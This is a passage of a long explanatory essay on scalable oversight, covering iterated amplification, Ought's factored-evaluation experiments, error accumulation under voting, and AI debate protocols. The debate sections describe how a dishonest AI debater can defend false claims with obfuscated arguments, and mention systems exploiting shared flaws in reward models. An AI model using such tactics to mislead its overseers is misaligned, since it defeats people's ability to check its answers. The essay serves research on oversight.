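Ought responded with a rule called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree, and on every other branch each accepts the other's answer. If every judge asks six questions and the tree goes three levels down, a complete game needs 259 judges (1 + 6 + 36 + 216), while a single path needs four.

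The rule lets games finish, but the experts, who have read the whole text, now do the hardest part of the work by choosing which part of the question matters. This is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a malicious expert can win anywhere, since that expert will steer towards the weakest point. It is a weaker test of whether a judge without the context can find that point.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reading questions. It planned to write strategies in-house and test them on single-layer trees. In its next experiment, participants checked finished arguments one step at a time (Ought, 2020).

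### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought such results were predictable. In August 2022 he argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has already seen how badly companies split intellectual work. He blamed this mainly on a lack of people who can coordinate others and a lack of clean boundaries between jobs, not on selfishness, since most employees mean well.

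In one of his examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. That gap has persisted for centuries, even though people have had strong financial reasons to close it.

Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as it does on assembly lines. He objected to relying on splitting in general, because if a method splits every problem into subproblems, a single problem that doesn't split can ruin the result. He called the piece a rant and said his considered views were kinder.

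An engineer in the discussion that followed described this happening on a team of ten. People had to keep explaining things to one another until each understood much of everyone else's work, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

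Christiano and colleagues had already argued that a split need not be efficient as long as it helps a little. They conceded that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. In their account, a final copy of X answers the original question after seeing all the subanswers, so it does better than a copy that has not seen them.

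This addresses the drawbacks of splitting a question, but not the problem of the ambulance bridge on page 83. If no subquestion covers that page, the composite's answer will contain the same error however many copies of X contribute, and X will be trained on that answer. Subanswers also don't always help. A planner who is told that the forecasts are "accurate to within 10%" may trust the comparison more than she did before asking.

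Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH, doubted that companies were the right comparison, because nearly all economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members want different things, and copies of one person would not. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant supported him with an example from the pandemic, when the members of a shared house spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, at a price of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, and the negotiations mostly stopped. They had trusted one another all along, but none of them had known what a given activity was worth to the others. Dai replied that a method with almost unlimited free labour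 can use some of it to find such things out. That may be true when somebody knows what to ask about, but it is less convincing when nobody suspects there is anything to find.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before anyone played the relay that ten-minute turns would be close to hopeless on one of the harder problems, with a slowdown of more than fifty times. He remained more hopeful about AI because developers could teach an elaborate method to one model and then copy it, whereas every new employee in a company has to learn its working methods. Wentworth accepted this point but added that if the case for splitting depended on it, testing such methods on people should be a high priority.

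A relay player starts out knowing nothing about the work so far, whereas a copy of X late in training has practised on thousands of related questions and may know what planners usually mean when they ask about forecasts. The human experiments had no equivalent of distillation, so they tested a harder version of the task than X would face at that stage. But X learns what planners mean only from composites that already answer well, so early in training people would still have to write subquestions for a helper that knows very little.

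Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest where people cannot tell beforehand what will matter, and the engineer's laser illustrates it better than the relay's four solved problems do. Neither side had measured whether such cases are common enough to defeat the method.

### Evidence from language models

The newer evidence, from 2025 and 2026, is about language models rather than people. It is indirect evidence about whether people can split questions, and more direct evidence about whether a model could do the splitting in place of H.

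Models are not naturally good at splitting questions. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave several models two tools, one to read part of a long document and one to pass a subtask to a fresh copy of the same model. GPT-5.4 and two others used the second tool only sporadically, and sometimes they passed the copy the original question unchanged. Passing a question on unchanged is also what leaves HCH without a definite answer. Claude Opus 4.6 split too much, building huge trees of subtasks. It used more than $300 of computing on a test of 100 questions and still counted wrongly.

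Whether splitting helps depends heavily on the task. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, compared single models with teams on four benchmarks. They also gave a precise account of where a task can be cut. They draw the steps of a finished task as a network, in which one step depends on another if forgetting the earlier one would make the later one noticeably worse. A "bridge edge" is a single link whose removal would break the network into two separate parts. A task with such links can go to two workers who need to share only one result. Their own method, SAIGE, starts a helper only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna:

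| Task | One model alone | Three earlier ways of splitting | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Every form of splitting lowered the score on the two programming tasks, so it failed to meet even the modest requirement that it help a little. Splitting mostly helped on the other two tasks. Yuan and colleagues point out that the true bridge edges are known only once the work is finished, so whoever splits a task has to guess where they are. The planner has the same problem with page 83. Adding more helpers or more levels of delegation did not reliably improve results, which is discouraging for a method that depends on repeated splitting.

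Other work finds larger benefits on long tasks. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which tested models operating a phone, removing the division of labour cut the success rate by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short, single-screen tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains such results as a trade-off. A single model becomes less accurate as its context fills up, while a team does somewhat worse each time one member hands work to another. If a model already fails often on the smallest pieces, splitting the task cannot make up for that.

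Much of the gain in these studies comes from giving each model less text to keep track of. People also lose track of long documents, but how much a model benefits is weak evidence of how much they would. A large team's success also doesn't prove that its members could work without seeing the whole. Sandlund mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That is strong evidence that models can divide very hard intellectual work, but those agents did not work under the restrictions that Ought placed on its judges.

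Models can learn to split questions better. Sandlund trained a small model on worked examples of delegation, with each copy limited to about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. On questions that required adding up information across a long document, it scored 0.56 at 80,000 tokens, against 0.54 for GPT-5.4, which was given the whole document. At 160,000 tokens the small model scored lower, 0.46 against 0.56, and at 320,000 the two were almost level.

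One of the training questions asked how many sections of a document contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. Each helper reads only part of the document, and a single total from each is not enough to answer the question. The model at the top has to work out that it needs two counts for every section and ask the helpers for them. Sandlund's examples taught the model to do this for counting, searching and tracking changes, where the question determines what each helper must report. The transit question does not determine this, so much of the planner's job is working out what to ask for.

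## Mistakes and disagreement, and how they accumulate

Even a planner who knows what to ask for will sometimes get a question wrong, and in a large tree of subquestions somebody almost certainly will. The damage depends partly on how often people make mistakes, but more on whether they all make the same ones.

### Slips, differences of opinion and blind spots

Suppose a whole department works on the choice between the two transit designs. One planner copies the first design's forecast as 4,000 passengers a day instead of 40,000. This is a random slip, because her colleagues are unlikely to make it too and she would probably get the figure right if she copied it again.

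Two other planners have the figures right but honestly disagree, because one would accept a year of roadworks for a shorter commute and the other wouldn't. Polling a hundred more planners would show which view is more common, but not which is correct, if either is.

The department also has to say who would be worse off under each design. If most planners forget the people who travel at night, they are making a systematic error, a mistake that most people make on the same question. A second opinion does little to help, because the second planner will probably forget them too, and the records will look reassuring because the planners agree.

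### One wrong answer in 121

A tree with five levels, in which every question above the bottom level splits into three, contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. If handling each question counts as one decision, and people get 1% of decisions wrong, independently, the chance that all 121 are right is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%.

If three people make each decision by majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least two of them get the same question wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), and the chance that the whole tree is right rises to about 96%. But if all three get the same 1% of questions wrong, voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

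| How the 1% of errors arises | All 121 right, one person each | All 121 right, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 30% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths slips, one-tenth shared by everyone | 30% | 86% |
| All shared by everyone | 30% | 30% |

Voting makes answers less accurate when most people, but not all, are wrong. If 60% of planners would miss the night passengers, one planner chosen at random is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

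Majority voting can correct slips with only a few voters per decision, even in very large trees. A tree with ten levels and three subquestions per question has 29,524 decisions, and a majority of seven voters on each still gets the whole tree right about 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the same effect with language models. Its method collects answers to each step until one leads by a fixed number of votes, and the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

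But voting cannot supply a skill that the voters lack. *LEAD* (2026) took 32 votes from the model o4-mini at each step of a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Accuracy with voting came close to its upper limit, which was the model's accuracy when it was told each move and only had to carry it out.

These figures for the tree assume that one wrong decision anywhere ruins the final answer, but many errors are harmless. If a planner overstates the price of bus shelters by 5%, the choice between designs costing €900 million and €700 million is unlikely to change. Other errors get caught. The 2018 shortest-path script, for example, discarded replies that failed a lookup. But 1% is an optimistic estimate of human error. The online raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were wrong about a quarter of the time on single sentences, and at that rate a majority of three independent voters is still wrong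 16% of the time.

Voting can also distort honest disagreement. Suppose the city will choose the first design only if it is affordable and would carry enough extra passengers to matter. One planner thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the first does, and a third thinks only the second does. Each subquestion gets a "yes" by two votes to one, so the tree's answer is the first design, although two of the three planners would reject it.

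### What training does with wrong answers

Iterated amplification trains X on the tree's answers, so the harm from wrong answers depends on what X learns from them. Distillation can remove some slips, because a model that trains on many similar questions and gives the answer it finds most likely can become more accurate than its labels. For example, image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty wrong labels for every right one, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

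If that happened at every stage, mistakes would not accumulate across 121 decisions, because each new composite would start from replies that training had already corrected. The 2018 experiments show no sign of this, since X always lagged slightly behind the composite. The digit labels also stayed fixed throughout training, whereas an error in X can enter the composite's next answer, which then becomes a training label for X.

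Training is good at finding regular patterns, including systematic errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems trained on flawed human supervision will make the mistakes that later human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Training for approval makes this worse because it removes only the errors people can see. The paper is about AI that does safety research, but its argument applies wherever reviewers share the blind spots of the people who supplied the data.

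### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a more general version of the vote, which he called reliability amplification. He thought iterated amplification would need it, because combining many decisions makes a system more capable but less reliable. If an answer depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the answer is bad about 10% of the time, and after several rounds failure is close to certain.

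His procedure starts with three agents that discuss a problem and then each propose an action. Each agent approves or rejects every proposal, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If an agent is bad with probability ε, the chance that two or more of the three are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. The difficult case, with one bad agent and two good ones, is far more common, at about 3%. The procedure improves on a random choice only if good agents can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance.

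Taking the majority result from three computers works because every working computer returns the same number, but three competent planners may well propose three different networks, leaving no majority. Christiano imagined a problem with 99 good answers and one bad one, where agents choose at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the risk of choosing it never falls below 1%.

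Reliability is also harder to maintain on long projects. Suppose the city builds the first line of one planner's network, and only she knows how she intended the other lines to connect. If she later makes mistakes, her colleagues cannot take over. The group would need a shared plan that any of them could continue, and agreeing on one would leave less time for the transit problem. Reliability amplification therefore reduces ability somewhat. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that alternating the two kinds of amplification would increase both ability and reliability. If not, he thought accumulating failures could make the approach unworkable.

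The proposal addresses agents that occasionally turn out bad, whatever question they are given. A reader pointed out that if most agents fail on a question, the procedure would make failure more likely. Christiano treated such questions as part of a separate problem that also includes inputs that corrupt H.

It also needs agents that fail independently, but three copies of the same X may all give the same wrong reply. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, which are trained to score answers as human raters would. Groups did better than single models, and did best when their members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage of a language model's training. But systems trained against these groups could still exploit some flaws, because every model in the group made similar errors.

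### Forty-nine arguments about films

In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought tested how well people's judgements of separate steps combine. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. They supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument.

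Each judge worked on one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one failed step was enough to reject it, as in the arithmetic above.

The analysis covered 49 claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. In trees of depth one, judges saw quotations for and against the main claim. Trees of depth two added the subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps, with 7.5 judgements per step.

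To turn these judgements into a verdict, the researchers had to choose which judgement to use when judges disagreed, such as the median or one near the bottom, and how high that judgement had to be for the step to pass. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Depth and settings | Precision | Recall |
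|---|---|---|
| One, settings fitted afterwards | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Two, settings fitted afterwards (near-lowest judgement above 23%) | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Two, 25th-percentile judgement above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two, median judgement above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The precision of 0.91 comes from accepting ten true claims and one false one, with settings the researchers chose after seeing the data. Under two other reasonable-looking settings, precision was 0.60, which is not much better than accepting claims at random, since about half of all the claims were true.

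The best result came from using almost the lowest estimate on each step, not anything like a majority vote, so one very doubtful judge could get an argument rejected. Judges disagreed widely, but they also leaned towards belief, and their average estimate was above 50% even for most of the false claims. Using the average would have let more false claims through. Extra votes cannot remove this kind of systematic error, but giving more weight to the sceptics offset some of it.

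Ought counted nine false claims that passed at the 25th-percentile setting, though its published precision implies eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges had not noticed that a crucial piece of evidence was missing, and in eight a single step was too complex. Ought also blamed ambiguous or figurative language in three trees and badly chosen rebuttals in two, and it thought the claim might not have been false in three.

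One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The review mentioned that one was a college graduate, but the context showing that they were adults was spread over several passages and did not fit into a short rebuttal.

Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because they could answer only with quotations and you can't show that something is missing by quoting a passage.

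The method also rejected twelve true claims at that setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In others, the evidence did not divide well. For example, a reviewer can show over two paragraphs that a film is good without writing a sentence that says so.

The researchers listed many limitations. Their own staff wrote the claims and arguments, and some people judged more than one step of the same tree. The data did not show whether depth two was better than depth one, which is the comparison that matters most for a method built on repeated splitting. Wei Dai later commented under the announcement by Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent.

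### A flaw that nobody can find

In the experiment on film reviews, an expert who had read everything could at least see what was wrong. Beth Barnes, Christiano and others found a more serious difficulty in 2020 while testing AI debate with people playing the AI systems. In debate, two systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until they reach a point that a human judge can settle directly. In arguments about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often defend a false conclusion with steps that all looked sound. The honest debater knew that one of the steps had to be wrong but could not find it.

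They called these obfuscated arguments and gave a recipe for making them. Someone defending a false claim F picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things, "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F". Exactly one of these is false, but anyone who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The same trick splits each assertion into two more. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, of which one is false, and each is more than 99% likely to be true. A judge who checks ten at random has an 8% chance of reaching the false one.

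The honest debater can object that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest critic can make the same objection to a long argument that is correct, and the judge sees little difference between the two cases.

Iterated amplification can produce wrong answers that are hard to detect, even when nobody is dishonest. The human, H, may split a question into subquestions that the model, X, cannot answer, and X replies anyway. The final answer is wrong, but nobody can tell it from a correct one without working through the whole tree of subquestions. A majority vote on each step doesn't help if nobody can tell which step is false.

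### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed different rules in reply, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining question. Alice's reward depends on whether she identified the direction of Bob's errors and on how large they were.

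Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she defends that subclaim in the same way, he is off by about a hundredth in the next round. Alice earns almost nothing, because she can't identify the flaw either.

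Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low using only moderately more computation than she does. The first result assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and that her argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion holds if most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, and longer chains are less stable because ρ grows with their length.

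The protocol deals safely with unstable arguments by rejecting them, even when they are correct. This could matter a great deal in the transit case, where the claim "This design has no fatal problem" is true only if every possible fatal problem is absent. The closed ambulance bridge on page 83 is enough to make that claim false, however favourable the evidence on other points.

The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number must stay small. He must know roughly what Alice knows, as he would if both were copies of one model. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the original preprint's main theorem, caused by how the preprint defined stability.

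In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She pointed out that her problem had been to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated avoids accepting obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects those honest ones. Geoffrey Irving agreed that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. It is still unknown whether most questions people care about have stable arguments. One way to build such arguments is to collect many independent pieces of evidence, but then somebody has to judge whether they are independent.

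*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describes a successor protocol that is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to examine. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, Bob can object because a single bad paper would overturn her majority. If she says that two-thirds support her when most are against her, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour, and Bob can find one by sampling a few.

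With five levels of such arguments, one pass down the tree has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of catching a lie. Several thousand passes are enough, even though a full tree with 99 papers at every split would have about 9.5 billion questions at the bottom. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so further progress would need some assumption about how people judge.

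### When the last human answer is wrong

Both protocols end with a person whose answer counts as the truth. Other researchers have tried to allow for that person being wrong, and slips are the easiest errors to handle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a 2024 protocol in which a person's answer can vary from one occasion to the next. When the debaters dispute an estimate, the verifier asks for many independent answers and averages them. Even if the result is no more sensitive than the human answers, the protocol's constants call for millions of answers to a single question, though constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires. The more basic limitation is that the average becomes the standard of truth. If 90% of planners forget the night passengers, the protocol will reproduce what that 90% thinks.

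Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second AI system. Their main method works if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the final result. They consider this a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers doesn't mean much. To meet it, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the wording misled a planner, rephrasing may help, but it will not remind her of passengers she never thinks about.

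*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that size and rewrite the human answers to them in any way. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after these changes. If she argues that a transit design is good for everyone, for example, Bob can rewrite every answer about night travel, because those questions are a tiny share of all the questions people might answer.

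This protects against the planners' blind spot even if nobody knows about it, but it has a serious drawback. Bob can do the same to any narrow topic, so a correct argument that depends on a few specialised answers also fails. A commenter raised this objection with an example from computing. If the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, Bob can rewrite every answer relevant to that program and stay well within his limit.

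The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet and on far more of the strange questions that trained debaters bring to them. It is also unclear how to measure ε when the questions have no answer key. One reply in the discussion was to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then reduce it a little. The second approach sets the margin by what keeps the system useful, and that margin may be smaller than safety requires.

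Errors can be related even when each answer is reasonable on its own. Suppose three passenger forecasts favour the first design, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same population projection, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine judgements linked like this. H would have to ask where the forecasts came from, and the copies of X that answer questions about each forecast separately cannot detect that the forecasts share a source.

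*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the person's mistakes in the chance that a false claim passes a check. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements one at a time, such as whether a speaker is due in two rooms at once. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the organiser performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each passed check multiplies a running score by the inverse of this bound. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if any check fails.

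The formula shows why more checking is not always better. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements, so a random check has at least a 5% chance of exposing a bad schedule. If the organiser performs 99% of checks correctly and will accept a 5% risk, she needs 60 passes in a row. But each check could also reject a good schedule by mistake, so a good schedule is guaranteed only about a 55% chance of passing all 60, even if the model always answers properly. If each check exposed a bad schedule half the time, five checks would be enough, and a good schedule would have at least a 95% chance of passing. The rule that rejected an argument about a film because of one weak step has the same drawback.

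The weakness is in c, whose values are assumptions because no people took part in the study. The theorem also requires c to hold for every check that might come up, after anything the model might have said, which is a lot to ask of someone who has come to trust the model. If the organiser makes even one systematic error, such as always overlooking clashes between sessions that run past midnight, c is zero for those checks, and the theorem guarantees nothing for any round in which one of them might come up. She could give those checks to someone else, but only if she already knew she was bad at them.

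## Learning to predict what the human will do

Majority votes, repeated checks and averages over many answers all reduce human error, but they take more human time, and iterated amplification already needs more of it than anyone can supply. H', the model that imitates H, therefore makes most of the decisions, so the method depends heavily on how well H' can predict what a person will do.

### What the decisions cost

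The table shows Christiano and colleagues' 2018 count of the decisions the scripted H had to supply for each task. The last column shows how long a person would need to make that many decisions at two minutes each.

| Task | Decisions from H | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 | 200 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 | 233 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 | 333 |
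| Union find | 20,000 | 667 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 | 800 |

Supervised learning on the same tasks took tens of millions of labelled examples. At two minutes each, even ten million would take one person about 170 years of full-time work, compared with 800 hours. Christiano and colleagues expect some reduction of this kind on realistic tasks too, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone.

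They also warned that realistic tasks would probably need far more decisions, since H' might have to be a good language model just to follow what H was doing. Two minutes per decision is also optimistic. A planner who needs twenty minutes to read the replies and choose her next subquestion would take 8,000 hours over 24,000 decisions, and a majority vote of three planners would triple that. But a modern language model already knows much about how people ask questions, which should reduce the number of decisions needed. Nobody has measured the net effect for iterated amplification with people.

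### Many good next questions

The scripts were easy to predict. In the permutation task, the software writes powers in binary, where halving a number means dropping its last digit: 6 is 110 and 3 is 11. To imitate H on σ⁶(1), H' has to delete one digit, ask X for σ³(1), and then ask X for σ³ of the number it returns. Every record follows the same rule, so H' learns the same thing from each one. Union find and shortest path have the most complicated rules and needed the most decisions.

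A planner usually has several good subquestions to choose from. If four are equally good and planners choose evenly among them, even a perfect H' will match a particular planner only a quarter of the time. An H' that produced one of the four and otherwise produced nonsense could have the same match rate. Matches are harder to judge in free text, because two planners can ask the same thing in different words, and somebody has to decide whether the questions are equivalent.

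*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people differ in the subquestions they write. Two workers split each political claim into yes-or-no subquestions, and the researchers compared the results by hand for 50 claims. About 18% of one worker's subquestions had no counterpart in the other's set. That is good agreement, but the workers had the advantage of having read a professional fact-checker's explanation of the verdict, and their job was to write the questions it answered. Planners who start from the transit question alone would probably differ more.

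The researchers also trained a model to write the subquestions from the claim alone. It recovered 74% of those that follow from the claim's wording, but only 18% of those that depend on something the claim merely implies. One claim was that a politician had bought Tesla stock the day before the president signed an order about electric vehicles. People asked whether this was insider trading, which the claim never mentions. The question "Which passengers travel at night?" is similar, since nothing in the wording of the transit problem suggests it. When the model could read the fact-checker's explanation too, it recovered half of the implied subquestions, so much of the difficulty came from missing background.

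### Two sound methods and a bad mixture

Differences between planners can do more damage than a low match rate suggests. Suppose the €900 million and €700 million cover only the construction of the two transit designs. The first design also costs €20 million a year to run and the second €30 million, and the city plans for thirty years. One planner adds the construction cost to thirty years of running costs. Another divides the construction cost by thirty and adds one year of running costs. Both methods are sound, and the first design is cheaper under both.

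| Construction cost | Running cost | First design (€ million) | Second design (€ million) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sum | Thirty years | 1,500 | 1,600 | First |
| One year's share | One year | 50 | 53 | First |
| Whole sum | One year | 920 | 730 | Second |
| One year's share | Thirty years | 630 | 923 | First |

Suppose half the planners use each method, and H' chooses its subquestions about construction and running costs independently, asking each as often as planners do. It will mix the two methods half the time. In half of those cases, it will add the whole construction cost to a single year of running costs and recommend the wrong design, even though each subquestion is one that competent planners ask.

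Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with political claims. A model that wrote all the subquestions for a claim in one sequence recovered 58% of the human-written ones, while a model that sampled them one at a time recovered 43% and produced many near-duplicates.

The 2018 design gives some protection, because H' receives the earlier subquestions and replies as input before it produces the next subquestion. After a subquestion about the whole construction cost, it can learn to produce one about thirty years of running costs. A perfect predictor of this kind would produce only sequences that some planner might have written.

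Even a perfect predictor could not keep separate branches of the tree consistent. Suppose the predictor, H', sends one copy of X a question about the cost of the first design and another copy a question about the cost of the second. If planners disagree about whether "cost" includes running costs, one copy may include them and return €1,500 million for the first design, while the other leaves them out and returns €700 million for the second. Each figure is correct under the definition used, and neither copy has access to the other's work. H' could avoid this by specifying what to include, but it will learn to do that only if the planners did.

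The developer could collect all 800 hours of decisions from one planner, but at 40 hours a week that would take twenty weeks. Twenty planners could finish in a week, but H' would have to learn from twenty sets of habits. A manual could settle the conventions in advance, though it would turn H into someone who follows rules.

### Why the records go out of date

Developers cannot collect all 800 hours before training starts, because what a person asks depends on what X can answer. Early in training, when X's replies are mostly nonsense, a sensible planner asks for individual figures she can check. Later, she can ask X which groups of passengers each design would leave worse off and follow up on the reply.

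An H' trained only on the early records will keep generating questions that call for single figures long after X can do better. The composite then gains little from X's new abilities, and X has little new to learn from it. A script can produce the fresh records that H' needs with almost no effort, but if the records come from people, a developer has to keep planners available for as long as X is changing. This would be true even if X's answers had no effect on the planners' judgement.

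The practice questions have to change too. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer might start with the questions people care about and then have to work out the rest of the distribution. One way would be to run H' on those questions, add every subquestion it generates, and repeat. In a tree with five levels and three subquestions at each split, one starting question produces 120 more. If the software were equally likely to pick any question in the tree for practice, two-thirds would come from the bottom level, and fewer than one in a hundred would be questions people originally wanted answered. Giving each level an equal share, as in the permutation task, avoids this imbalance.

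The harder problem is that X practises on the subquestions H' asks, and people may ask others. Suppose H' never asks about a transit strike ten years ago. X gets no practice on strikes, so a planner who asks about one gets a useless reply. After a few such replies she may stop asking, and H' will learn from her new records that planners don't ask about strikes. New human data would then reinforce the gap in X's training. To prevent this, a developer could collect some subquestions from people before they see any replies from X.

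### Ought's attempts with GPT-2

In 2019, Ought tried to automate people's decompositions with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tiny by today's standards. One system worked on Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions such as "Which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" It split each question into parts, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

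The other project was closer to the job of H'. People showed how to estimate quantities such as the number of cells in a particular species of frog, for example by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. On unseen examples, GPT-2's predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time. It could learn from the demonstrations only when they followed a rigid format, with a restated question, numbered quantities and a formula to combine them, which made Ought's human data more like data generated by a script.

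Ought also estimated how much data such a model would need. On small decomposition tasks, the model's prediction error on new examples followed a power law, so each halving of the error required multiplying the data by a constant factor, which depended on the task. If the factor were eight, a developer with 800 hours of decisions would need 6,400 hours to halve the error and 51,200 to halve it again. These estimates helped Ought compare ways of writing down the demonstrations and settle on the rigid format. Ought described its results as weak initial evidence that training language models on decompositions might be promising.

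### What current models can predict

Models have become much better at writing acceptable subquestions. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, on questions about the contents of databases. Human annotators judged 250 of its 258 subquestions (97%) valid. This is a narrow domain, and the annotators judged whether a subquestion was a sensible step, not whether they would have asked it. Even if every subquestion is valid, the set can leave something out, or the system can combine the answers wrongly.

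Models also predict human judgements well when people apply a written rule. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same instructions for classifying texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

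Clearer instructions helped both people and models. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. A developer could therefore make H' much more accurate by writing a better manual for its annotators. But the students were sorting texts into two categories using someone else's definition. The models' success when H works from a rulebook is only weak evidence of how well they would predict a prudent person who is free to ask anything.

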